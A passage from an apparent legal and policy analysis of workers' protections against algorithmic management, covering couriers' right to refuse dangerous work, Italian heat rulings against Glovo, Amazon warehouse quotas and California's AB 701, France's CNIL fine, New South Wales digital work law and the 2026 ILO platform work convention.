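The American regulation requires a worker to seek a correction only "where possible", so sending a message that goes unanswered should be enough. Article 19(f) of Convention 155 is harder to apply because it tells the worker to report to an "immediate supervisor", whom she may not have. The EU directive directly covers workers who cannot reach their superior. Its drafters were probably thinking of a boss who was out of reach during an emergency, but the wording also fits a courier whose only superior is software. A platform might argue that its support chat is the superior, but that would be hard to defend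 if nobody who reads the chat can cancel an order or stop the delivery timer.

These protections exclude many couriers because of their employment status. The American regulation does not cover independent contractors, and therefore most app workers. In Britain, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers, so section 44 covers them. Deliveroo riders, who failed to establish the same status in a case about union recognition, could not use section 44. They failed mainly because their contracts let them send a substitute.

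Italian riders are in a better position even when they aren't employees. If a platform organises how they work, a 2015 law applies employment rules to them, including those on safety. Italy's safety code forbids any penalty for workers who leave a serious, immediate and unavoidable danger.

### Heat, and Glovo's bonus for working in it

A storm is an easy case because the danger is obvious and soon over, but the danger from heat builds up over a shift. A courier who starts at noon in 34°C will probably survive any particular delivery, so she can't easily say which one she was entitled to refuse. By the time the danger is clearly imminent, she may be too confused to recognise it. Injuries from the pace of warehouse work raise the same problem because they develop over months or years.

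Governments can deal with this by setting the hours themselves. In July 2025 the Greek labour ministry ordered outdoor manual workers and couriers in the hottest areas to stop work between noon and 5 p.m. Almost every Italian region took measures that summer, according to Worklimate (2025), a research project that forecasts heat risks for workers. L'Indipendente's *Il protocollo varato dal governo per proteggere i lavoratori dal caldo estremo* (2025) reported that Piedmont was the first to extend its protection to delivery riders. Regione Piemonte's order cites the article of the criminal code on disobeying the authorities. A rider covered by a compulsory stop doesn't need to prove what she believed or report to anyone, but she loses the income from lunchtime deliveries unless somebody pays her for the break.

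After the floods in Valencia in October 2024, Spain introduced up to four days' paid leave for workers who cannot travel to work because of official restrictions or serious and imminent danger, including from extreme weather. Only employees are entitled to this leave.

In early July 2025, Glovo offered its Italian riders a bonus of 2 per cent per delivery from 32°C, 4 per cent from 36°C and 8 per cent above 40°C. On a delivery worth €2.50, the top rate came to 20 cents. The company said the bonus was to help riders buy water and sun cream. Unions objected that it paid people to take a greater risk, and Glovo soon suspended it. The amounts were too small to tempt many riders, but the principle was bad because riders would have earned the most per delivery when they had the most reason to stop.

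On 8 July 2025 a Milan judge, Antonio Lombardi, ordered Glovo's Italian company, Foodinho, to supply riders with protective equipment and water and to consult the regional safety representative for Palermo and Trapani about heat. The representative had sued Foodinho with the backing of three CGIL unions. He said that more than 7,000 riders had no safety representative of their own, because only the 46 office staff had voted in the company's election.

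This wasn't the first such order. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a union handbook, lists 2022 rulings from Palermo against Uber Eats and Glovo over heat. But the Milan case dealt more fully with whether riders are really free to stop.

Foodinho argued that nobody had to work in the hottest hours, that logging off had no consequences and that 75 per cent of deliveries took place in the evening. In his order of 18 August, published by the Tribunale di Milano (2025), Lombardi answered that this freedom risked becoming a "mera astrazione" (mere abstraction), because riders earned barely enough to support themselves and their families and in practice had to keep working in bad conditions.

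By then Foodinho was offering riders 10 cents per delivery for water when the temperature reached 32°C, 50 cents a day for mineral salts and a one-off €5 for a bottle. The judge found this plainly inadequate. He ordered the company to give each rider a cap, sunglasses, sun cream, mineral salts and an insulated bottle, and to pay 30 cents towards water for every delivery completed at 25°C or above.

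His own figures suggest that 30 cents per delivery is still too little. He accepted that a person working in such heat needs about a litre of water an hour, that half a litre of chilled water costs about €1, and that riders complete about two deliveries an hour in the daytime. A daytime rider therefore gets 60 cents an hour towards about €2 of water. In the evening, at four or five deliveries an hour, the payment is €1.20 to €1.50. Riders get nothing towards water for time they spend resting.

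Lombardi considered whether the money might encourage riders to work in the heat and thought it wouldn't, because the amount was small and didn't rise with the temperature. Staffieri (2025), in *Salute e sicurezza sul lavoro*, reads the order as a ruling on the legitimacy of the heat bonus. The order doesn't expressly rule on Glovo's percentages, but the judge's reasons for accepting a flat payment would count against a bonus that rises with the temperature.

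The Tribunale di Milano's final judgment, on 10 December 2025, covers storms as well as heat. The court ordered Foodinho to consult the safety representative on when to suspend deliveries in dangerous weather, to complete its risk assessment and to hand over what it knew about dangerous areas of the two cities. The court didn't order the company to suspend deliveries at any particular temperature or wind speed. It also set no daily fine for delay, partly because Foodinho had cooperated with the earlier orders.

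The representative also wanted Foodinho to assess the stress caused by automated ranking, which matters for riders' ability to refuse work. Judge Lombardi rejected this request because riders had no duty to log in and could reject an order even after accepting it, and because Foodinho had abolished slot booking and its reward system in May 2025. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in August, when he called riders' freedom to stay at home an abstraction because they needed the money. The end of the ranking, which nobody disputed, is a real difference, but riders still needed the money.

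The industry has since relied on voluntary measures. Mixer Planet's *AssoDelivery, più misure a tutela dei rider contro il caldo* (2026) reports that the Italian delivery companies' association renewed and extended its 2025 heat guidelines, which include training and information in several languages. In 2025, Foodinho's app was already advising riders to drink plenty of water and take breaks in air-conditioned places, while the company paid them by the delivery.

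### Orders that are unreasonable but not dangerous

Many automated instructions are foolish but not dangerous. An app might send an employed courier across the city for one coffee when a colleague is standing outside the café. The laws on dangerous work do not apply, so ordinary employment law determines whether she has to go.

In the United States, an at-will employee can usually lose her job for refusing work she thinks is unsafe, but there is an exception for employees who act together. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court noted that employees already had a right to strike over safety. It cited *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), in which seven men without a union had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop in Baltimore. The Court in that case didn't ask whether walking out was a reasonable response. Two employed couriers who refuse together to work in the cold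 may therefore have more protection than one who refuses alone, though contractors don't have this right.

English law requires employees to obey orders that are lawful, reasonable and within the scope of their contract. Danger can make an order unreasonable. The Ottoman Bank told an Armenian employee named Chakarian to stay in Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities had previously sentenced him to death, and dismissed him when he fled. In 1930, the judges held that he hadn't been obliged to risk his life. In a second case against the bank that year, an employee named Bouzourou lost because the danger he feared was less immediate. Managers are allowed to be inefficient, so the employer of the courier with the coffee may still be entitled to give her an absurd order.

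German law requires an employer to use "reasonable discretion" when giving instructions, which means weighing the employee's interests against its own. In a 2017 case about a man who had refused a transfer from Dortmund to Berlin, the Federal Labour Court held that an employee need not follow an unreasonable instruction, even provisionally while waiting for a court to rule on it. But if the court later finds the instruction reasonable, the employee's refusal was a breach of contract.

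An order issued by software is still the employer's order. Automation may even weaken the employer's case under the German rule. A human dispatcher can say he knew about a courier's bad knee and sent her anyway because nobody else was free. If the software had no information about her knee and no person looked at the assignment, the company will find it hard to show that anyone weighed her interests.

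A self-employed courier has no general duty to obey the app. She can decline a delivery, and if she has already accepted it, the contract determines what she owes for not finishing. But the platform may be free to respond by ending the contract, unless a deactivation law like Australia's or Seattle's covers her.

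## Automated work quotas in warehouses

Warehouse workers are mostly employees, so unlike self-employed couriers they can't decline the next task. They usually dispute the pace the software sets, and a picker who falls behind can lose her job even if she never refused a task. Article 12 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, which bans undue pressure on workers, generally doesn't apply to warehouses.

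### From a scan to a warning

Amazon's warehouse workers carry handheld scanners that record the item and time of each scan. From these records, software can calculate how many items a worker handles per hour and how long the scanner is idle. Amazon called this idle time "time off task".

Workers can be disciplined for missing a standard by a small margin. A Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal reports that in October 2017 Amazon warned a New Jersey worker that he might lose his job because he was processing 164 items an hour, against a target of about 175. He was taking 22 seconds per item instead of just under 21. He had also been written up for a break that ran four minutes over, according to Insurance Journal's *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022). A New York worker was written up for four errors in a week of more than 15,800 correct picks.

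The period over which software averages a worker's rate can matter as much as the target. Suppose a picker has to reach 175 items an hour and spends 12 minutes walking to the toilet and back. If the software scores each hour separately and counts the break as working time, she has to pick at a rate of 219 items an hour for the other 48 minutes. If it averages her rate over an eight-hour shift, she needs about 180 an hour for the rest of the shift.

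In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices, that the company's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon had fired about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse in just over a year, roughly a tenth of the workforce, CBS News reported.

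KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* records that Amazon later said its own lawyer had got this wrong. Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity* reports that supervisors could override the process and that workers in the bottom 5 per cent got retraining. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because if software issues a termination that a supervisor can cancel, a supervisor who does nothing lets it go ahead. As with Uber's reviewers in Kraków, the value of this oversight depends heavily on how often anyone asked the worker what had happened.

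Amazon workers could get a written warning for 30 minutes off task in a day and could be fired for 120 minutes, according to labor board documents described in Raw Story's *New documents reveal harsh scrutiny Amazon workers toil under in warehouses* (2022).

Amazon told Reuters that the old write-ups did not reflect its current policies, and that in June 2021 it began averaging time off task over a longer period before approaching an employee. It did not say how long that period was. In 2024 it said that it had no fixed quotas and judged employees over a long period against the rest of their site's team.

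That is gentler than scoring every hour, but when workers are compared with their colleagues, five people in a team of 100 are always in the bottom 5 per cent, even if all 100 are faster than last month. A worker also can't know in advance how fast she must work to stay out of that group. According to *Amazon report appendix C*, from the Senate HELP Committee, the US Senate committee responsible for labour, Amazon rarely tells workers exactly what its productivity goals are, although they know they can lose their jobs for missing them.

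### California's AB 701

California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since 1 January 2022, was the first state law on warehouse quotas. It covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across several warehouses in the state, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*. Farm-product warehouses are exempt.

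The employer must tell the worker in writing how many tasks or how much material each quota requires, in what period, and what discipline she may face for missing it. The employer may not discipline her for missing a quota it hasn't disclosed.

An employer also may not enforce a quota that prevents a worker from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including a reasonable time to walk there) or complying with safety law. This is the part of AB 701 closest to a right to refuse. For example, an employer can't punish a picker for missing a target that left her no time to fetch a ladder instead of climbing a shelf. Under the California Legislature's *AB-701 Warehouse distribution centers* (2021), time spent complying with safety rules also counts as productive time. Meal and rest breaks normally don't, but treating them as idle time would push workers to skip them, so a careful employer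 would leave them out of the calculation altogether.

If a worker believes a quota made her miss a break or violate a safety rule, she can ask for a description of her quotas and the last 90 days of her own speed data. The employer has 21 days to answer. She doesn't need proof to make the request, which is sensible because the proof is probably in the data. Former employees can ask once.

The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. According to the National Law Review's *California passes legislation regarding job performance quotas*, a court must presume retaliation if the employer takes any adverse action within 90 days of a worker's quota complaint or first data request of the year. If a picker asks for her data on 1 March and her employer moves her to a worse shift on 10 May, it has to show that it had another reason, but if it waits until 10 June, she has to prove the connection.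 The EU directive shifts the burden of proof only for dismissal and its equivalents, so California gives workers more protection against milder penalties. An employer can still rebut the presumption, most likely by citing the worker's low rate.

Workers can sue for a court order against an unlawful quota. Even if no worker complains, state safety or compensation officials must notify the Labor Commissioner when a warehouse's annual injury rate is at least 1.5 times the industry average, according to Ogletree Deakins.

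In June 2024 the Labor Commissioner announced penalties of $5.9 million against Amazon for 59,017 violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands, or $100 per violation. The commissioner found that Amazon had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it compared workers with their peers. It appealed the penalties.

AB 701 defines a quota as a required speed or quantity, within a set period, that a worker can be disciplined for missing. A rule that the slowest 5 per cent get a warning has the same effect, but the speed needed to avoid a warning isn't known until the week is over. If that took the rule outside the law, employers could, perversely, avoid disclosure by making their targets less predictable. The commissioner's reading prevents this, though it may force an employer that ranks its staff to adopt a fixed minimum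 speed.

New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. Minnesota's law sets a lower threshold for investigating a site, at an injury rate 30 per cent above the industry average.

Business groups had opposed AB 701, arguing that California already guaranteed breaks and that the bill would mainly produce lawsuits. Breaks were already guaranteed, but a worker with a quota that left no time for them could not easily take one without falling behind.

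### How strong is the link between speed and injuries?

In December 2024 the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, under Bernie Sanders, reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The staff also found that in each of the previous seven years Amazon's warehouse workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies. The second gap is wider partly because the industry average includes Amazon, which is large enough to raise it. Amazon says it should be compared only with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees. Its record looks ordinary in that group, but a large share of those warehouses are its own.

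None of these comparisons isolates speed. Amazon's warehouses differ from others in their layout and robots, and perhaps in how carefully managers record injuries.

During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for missing speed targets and gave them more time off. According to the committee, the team behind an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria found that both changes reduced injuries and asked to keep them, but executives declined. Amazon replied that a second internal team had examined the methods and found the conclusions invalid. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses, including who came to work, which gives some reason to doubt the findings. The study is still unusually relevant because it examined the effect of removing the threat of discipline, not just whether fast warehouses are dangerous.

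Survey evidence is weaker. Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 2023. About 41 per cent said they had been injured on the job, and 69 per cent said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. However, injured workers may have been more likely to respond, and the survey had no comparison group from other companies.

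Washington State's safety inspectors cited several Amazon warehouses for a hazardous pace of work, but in 2024 a judge at the state's industrial appeals board rejected the allegations. Pace probably causes some of the injuries, but it is much less clear how many, or at what speed the risk starts to climb. A regulator would need to know this to set a maximum rate.

### France and the scanner data

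France's data protection authority approached the same scanners through the GDPR. On 27 December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, as CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains. CNIL accepted that a business like Amazon's could justify a scanner system. It objected to how closely Amazon watched people with it and to three indicators in particular:

- the "Stow Machine Gun", which flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one
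- "idle time", which flagged scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more
- "latency under ten minutes", which flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes

Amazon described 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, and supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan and the number of items scanned in the last hour. CNIL was concerned that workers might have to justify even a very short pause. It also considered keeping every indicator for every worker for 31 days excessive, since supervisors could manage with live data and weekly totals.

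Amazon said it measured idle time to catch problems in the supply chain, not to control workers' every movement. SecurityWeek reported that the company nevertheless agreed to turn off the speed flag and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30.

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million and ruled that all three indicators were lawful. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning that the speed flag was meant to catch storage errors and didn't require anyone to work at a particular pace. Idle time registered only after ten consecutive minutes, and the latency indicator covered only the minutes around scheduled breaks. The court upheld the finding on data retention because Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days.

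The court judged the indicators one at a time, and each looks fairly mild on its own. CNIL had given more weight to their combined effect on a worker who uses the scanner all day. CNIL's approach seems closer to how workers experience the indicators, but it is harder to turn into a rule that specifies which measure a company must remove.

### New South Wales and unsafe software

A New South Wales law treats the software as a possible safety hazard. The state's parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act on 12 February 2026, and it received assent six days later, according to NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025). HRD's *NSW’s digital work laws spark fierce battle over AI* reports that the vote was 20 to 17.

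A "digital work system" means an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. Under the new section 21A, a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that work allocated by such a system doesn't put a worker's health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the allocation leads to:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
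- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The business has to consider these four risks, which is a weaker duty than preventing them. But if a target is high enough to injure people, the stronger duty to ensure safety also applies. Both duties extend to anyone whose work the business influences or directs, so they can protect a self-employed courier as well as a warehouse picker.

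The Act also lets a union official who holds a safety entry permit and suspects a breach require the business to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect the relevant software. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* points out that officials could already inspect work systems. The requirement to assist is new, and it matters because an official can't learn how a system sets targets just by looking at the server. According to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, the official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to A$66,770.

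Most of this is not yet in force. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that only the provisions needed to write guidelines on union access, and to review the law, started at assent. The duties and the access power cannot start until at least a month after the regulator publishes the guidelines, and it planned three rounds of consultation before publishing them. The state's opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next election, due in March 2027.

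Businesses fear that union officials will see emails, payroll and personnel files. Parliament partly addressed this concern by deleting "software" from the definition, limiting access to suspected breaches, and excusing businesses from helping where doing so would break another law. A better objection is that "excessive or unreasonable" is too vague for a warehouse manager to tell from the Act whether 175 items an hour is too many. Lawyers cited by Mallesons also argue that the general safety duty already covered algorithms.

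Some safety professionals object to the law for a different reason. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Calls for NSW Government to rethink new digital safety laws for workplaces* (2026) describes the bill as "fundamentally flawed" because it singles out technology and ignores poor work design. A foreman can also set a dangerous pace, but workers can see the foreman. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* defends the access power, arguing that workers and their representatives need to see how the system allocates work.

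Other Australian states may follow. A national review of safety law published in October 2026 calls for an AI strategy that covers work allocation and intensity, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026).

### One higher target under each law

If a warehouse raises its target from 175 items an hour to 200, or one every 18 seconds, the right to leave immediate danger doesn't help a picker contest the increase.

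In California, the employer has to tell the picker her new target of 200. She can still go to the toilet, and can get her own data if she thinks the target made her miss a break. But the target is lawful, however tired she is, if it leaves time for breaks and complies with safety rules. In France, data protection law limits how long Amazon can keep the detailed record of her scans, but the 2025 ruling doesn't limit how fast Amazon can ask her to work. The New South Wales Act is the only one of the three laws that directly addresses whether 200 is too many. It sets no numerical limit, however, and the picker would probably need a union or an inspector to challenge the target.

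California's law is the most useful to an individual worker today, because it sets out when she may miss the target and protects her if she does. The New South Wales duty could do more for the workforce as a whole, if it ever takes effect, since it doesn't rely on employees to complain.

The Californian and French rules also have opposing effects on how long employers keep data. A Californian worker can demand 90 days of her speed data, while in France Amazon broke the law by keeping all of its indicators for 31 days. Deleting the data reduces surveillance but can also destroy evidence that a target was impossible. An employer could largely achieve both aims by keeping weekly totals for everyone and keeping detailed scans only when it has issued a warning, for as long as the worker can challenge that warning.

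## The 2026 global treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the ILO, the UN agency for work, adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work. It covers couriers, drivers and people who label data at home, whatever their employment status, but not warehouse staff whose employer uses similar software. The World Bank estimates that 154 million to 435 million people work through apps, according to a Reuters report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global* (2026).

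ILO delegates adopted the treaty by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each member country sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from unions, and they can vote differently. India's employer and worker delegates voted for the treaty while its government abstained, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws*. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among the countries voting against, and Britain among those abstaining.

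### A text agreed in private

Whether to have a binding treaty was in dispute until 2025. That June, employers' delegates and some governments, including those of Switzerland, India and the United States, opposed one, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Commits to International Standards on Gig Work* (2025). They lost by 1,480 votes to 1,064, according to *Is this a giant leap in the making?* by CICOPA, the international body for worker cooperatives. But the negotiators got through only about 15 per cent of the draft that year, and had two weeks in June 2026 for the rest.

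Negotiators finished the treaty partly by moving the hardest articles into private talks. The spokespersons for employers and workers negotiated the provisions on responsible use of software, explanation and review, and deactivation in front of the committee's chair, then presented governments with the result. The European Union's *ILC114* (2026), a closing statement to the committee, called this "unacceptable" because governments are the ones who have to ratify and implement the treaty.

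The secrecy also makes the treaty harder to interpret. When a phrase is unclear, lawyers often look at what the negotiators said about it, but there is little record of that for these articles. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, therefore treats the adopted text as the main guide and gives some weight to what governments said when they first saw it. De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, discloses that he assisted the workers' side during the negotiations and had earlier drafted a convention for the international trade union confederation.

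The ILO had also planned a recommendation, a non-binding document with more detailed guidance, but the negotiators ran out of time. Sangam Tripathy, who advises a federation of Indian app drivers and couriers, writes in Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* that the recommendation will come back for adoption in the next two to three years. Until then, each government has to interpret the treaty's vaguer phrases itself.

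### Leaving danger

Under Article 5 of the ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), platform workers may leave a work situation if they have reasonable justification to believe that it presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. They must not suffer "undue consequences" for leaving, and they must inform the platform without delay.

Article 5 takes its test almost word for word from Convention 155 but extends it to self-employed couriers and drivers. A courier also reports the danger to the platform instead of to an immediate supervisor, so a message through the app should be enough even if the only reply is automatic. But Article 5 leaves out Convention 155's rule that an employer can't require people to return while the danger continues. A courier who gets new offers during a storm would have to argue that the right to leave is of little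 use unless she can also stay away.

The word "undue" implies that a worker may have to accept some consequences. For example, a platform might fairly refuse to pay the full fee for a delivery nobody completed. De Stefano argues that workers should be able to withdraw without fear of any penalty, including an automated one. On that reading, the courier who sheltered from the storm should get back the points she lost on her acceptance rate. The wording supports him, since Article 5 makes no exception for automated penalties. But a platform doesn't have to accept this reading until national law spells it out. A government could do that in one sentence, by forbidding platforms to count offers that a worker misses after reporting a danger.

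De Stefano would also let an exhausted driver log off and an online worker stop viewing harmful material. The driver's case fits the wording well, since he could crash within minutes. Disturbing images, like warehouse work, usually do harm over months, so an online worker may struggle to show that any one image posed an imminent danger.

### What platforms must reveal

Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start work, that automated systems monitor or evaluate their work or generate decisions about it. Platforms must also tell workers how far these systems affect their working conditions or access to work. Workers' representatives must get the same information.

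This is much less than the EU directive requires. A platform could comply by telling a new courier that software ranks couriers and that the ranking strongly affects her shifts, without mentioning that declined orders count against her. The article also doesn't expressly require an update if the platform changes its formula after she joins. Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026), written with two other groups a month before the vote, asked for updates and for a public register of the systems in use.

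Under Article 14, governments must ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly and in line with the fundamental rights at work that ILO members must already respect. Labour Review considers this a loss for workers, because an earlier draft had placed a duty directly on platforms. De Stefano is more hopeful and reads it as a principle of "decent work by design", under which platforms must build these rights into their software from the start. This reads a lot into the word "responsible". But the fundamental rights include a safe and healthy working environment, so a government could cite Article 14 as well as Article 5 to ban rankings that penalise workers for avoiding danger.

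### Explanation and review

Article 15 comes closest to a right to contest a decision. Where an automated system generates decisions, a worker can request:

- a written explanation of significant decisions that adversely affect her working arrangements and access to work
- a review, "as appropriate", of a decision to withhold money the platform owes her, suspend or deactivate her account, or end her contract

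The platform must respond "without unreasonable delay", and governments must ensure that the review has "appropriate human involvement". The treaty doesn't specify a number of days or require the platform to reopen an account during the review.

A courier who starts getting fewer offers can therefore ask why. De Stefano thinks the platform should tell her whether acceptance rates, cancellations, ratings or fraud indicators played a part. But a drop in offers isn't on the list of decisions that a platform must review, so she may learn that it penalised her for declining orders and still have no right to a review under Article 15.

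The treaty also leaves unclear when a system has "generated" a decision. If a platform claimed, as Uber did in Amsterdam, that its software only flagged drivers and people decided, a court might find that a driver had no right to an explanation or a review. The driver could reasonably reply that the treaty, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, doesn't contain the limiting word "solely", so software can generate a decision even if a person then approves it. The EU directive avoids this dispute by also covering decisions that software only supports.

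"As appropriate" could mean that the review should suit the case, with a quick check for a missing fee and a fuller inquiry for a lost account. It could also let governments decide that some deactivations need no review. The first reading fits better with an article that singles out these decisions as the most serious, but a government could still adopt the second.

The biggest disagreement is over whether a person has to carry out the review. De Stefano argues that one must, because a second automated check that uses the same data and logic as the first isn't really a review. He says a person has to assess the decision, consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and be able to reverse the outcome. The European Union gives this view some support. Its statement, made just after governments received the text, welcomed "the principle of human review" in the treaty.

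The treaty requires platforms only to "have" appropriate human involvement, and a platform might claim to meet this if employees designed the review software and checked a sample of its results. Labour Review reports that the negotiators replaced a requirement of human review with this vaguer phrase, which makes it harder to argue that they meant human review. Only De Stefano's reading gives the review a purpose, and a court could well adopt it, but a worker shouldn't have to win that argument before anyone reads her appeal. The EU directive goes further by requiring a person to make the original decision.

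### Deactivation and disputes

Article 17 requires governments to prohibit platforms from suspending or deactivating workers on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". The March 2026 draft, as quoted by Privacy International, used "unjustified" instead of "unlawful". The change matters most in countries with no law on unfair deactivation. Without Australia's statute, for example, Uber's removal of Umair Ayyub over his ratings might have been lawful.

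De Stefano tries to restore some of the lost protection by reading the treaty broadly. He argues that "unlawful" covers breaches of general legal principles such as good faith, so it includes arbitrary or groundless deactivations. This argument should work better in countries whose contract law has a strong duty of good faith. English law, which shaped contract law in much of the Commonwealth, has no general duty of that kind. He also reads "suspension" as including shadow-banning, because the platform suspends the normal working of the account. That reading would help a worker who refuses a task and then gets less work, but it stretches the word's ordinary meaning.

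Article 17 contains no rule on the burden of proof, although Labour Review says it makes platforms responsible for justifying a deactivation. A government would have to add such a rule. The final text leaves out three protections that the civil society groups had asked for: notice before deactivation, reasons at the time without workers having to request them, and a pause while a person reviews the case.

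Article 5 strengthens Article 17. Once a country has made it illegal to penalise people for leaving serious and imminent danger, a platform that deactivates a courier for doing so is acting on unlawful grounds, even if her contract allows it.

Article 21 requires that workers and platforms have "easy access to safe, fair and effective dispute resolution mechanisms" and effective remedies. It doesn't specify a court or tribunal, or how workers will support themselves while they wait for a decision. For online workers, the bigger problem may be where they have to sue. For example, a data labeller in Nairobi might have a contract that requires her to bring a dispute over a $60 payment in California. Under Article 19, the law of the country where she works should "preferably" govern her terms, taking the contract into account. De Stefano argues that a clause like hers can't be upheld if it makes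 the remedy in Article 21 useless in practice. Labour Review warns that platforms will use "preferably" to override local law.

Platforms can also cite Article 24, which requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. The GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, leaves the decision on disclosure to a regulator or court, whereas Article 24 allows countries to do this but doesn't require it.

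### Too rigid or too loose

Employers' representatives and a few governments wanted a more flexible, less prescriptive treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* quotes the American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, warning that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation" and harm the workers they are meant to help. *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* (MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, 2026), written for the employers' law firm Littler, describes the provisions on automated management as "very heavily contested". One objection was that the ILO's mandate is to set standards for labour, not technology.

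That objection is weak against Article 15, which covers what a company owes someone after cutting off her income, not how anyone builds software. It is stronger against Article 14 if "responsible use" covers design. The complaint about rigidity is hard to reconcile with the final wording, which lets a government adjust the right to review for employment status, for what is "appropriate" and for what counts as reasonable delay. The complaint is still partly fair, because a rule on human review that suits a multinational may be expensive for a small platform, and few governments have much experience of enforcing one.

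On the employers' side, the World Employment Confederation, the trade body for employment agencies, welcomed the provisions on classifying workers in *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026), though the agencies did not get everything they wanted. An Indian union of platform workers rejected the treaty. Counterview's *'Warning, not a victory'* (2026) quotes the union's complaint that the text leaves "too much power with platforms, too much discretion with governments".

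### Ratification

The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. For each country after the first two, it takes effect twelve months after that country registers its ratification. No government appears to have ratified it yet or committed to a date for doing so.

Under the ILO's constitution, every member government must submit a new convention to its parliament or other competent authority within a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases, even if it voted against the convention. That authority does not have to act on it. The European Union spoke only of analysing national laws to prepare for "possible ratification". MacDonald and his colleagues consider ratification unlikely in the United States and more likely in Europe. In Mauritius, a union delegation met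 the labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius* by BWI, a global federation of building workers' unions.

A country that ratifies the treaty can implement it through legislation, collective agreements or court decisions. After consulting employers and unions, it may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if including them would cause substantial problems, but it has to give the ILO its reasons. It must also report regularly on how it applies the treaty. The ILO's supervisors can criticise a government publicly but can't fine it or order a platform to restore an account. A country can't withdraw until ten years after the treaty first comes into force.

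Courts can sometimes use the treaty more directly. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains that some national courts apply ratified ILO conventions, and others use ILO standards to interpret their own law, even when those standards don't bind them.

### Karnataka and its neighbours

India's government abstained, but the state of Karnataka already has a law that goes beyond the treaty in one respect. Its 2025 act on platform-based gig workers requires a platform to give a worker valid reasons in writing and 14 days' notice before terminating her work. She doesn't have to request the reasons, as she would under Article 15, and the rule applies whether or not software generated the decision. The contract must also list all the grounds for termination. But the company writes the contract, as under California's Proposition 22, so it could list enough grounds to cover almost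 anything.

Other Asian laws cover different parts of the treaty. Malaysia's Gig Workers Act 2025 provides for a tribunal to hear gig workers' disputes, which is one way to meet Article 21. Singapore's Platform Workers Act, in force since January 2025, focuses on injury compensation, retirement savings and collective representation.

A country could meet much of what the treaty requires on deactivation by combining Karnataka's notice period with a tribunal like Malaysia's. Article 5 would require another rule, because a courier who goes home because of a flood and then gets half as many offers hasn't had her work terminated, so the deactivation rules wouldn't protect her.

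## Do appeals and human review change outcomes?

Most rules on deactivation rely on a person to catch the platform's mistakes, either before an account closes or on appeal. Platforms hold the records and publish few of them, so it is hard to find out how often reviewers catch these mistakes. Published reinstatement rates range from 2 per cent to 90 per cent.

### What drivers and couriers report

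Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) draws on a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, conducted between December 2022 and March 2023. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, hired a platform worker in each of three cities to find respondents through social media and flyers in places such as restaurants and airports. The association's own report, *Fired by an App* (2023), is based on a survey of 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California that it conducted with the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group. The two groups sent the questionnaire to the association's members and advertised it on Facebook.

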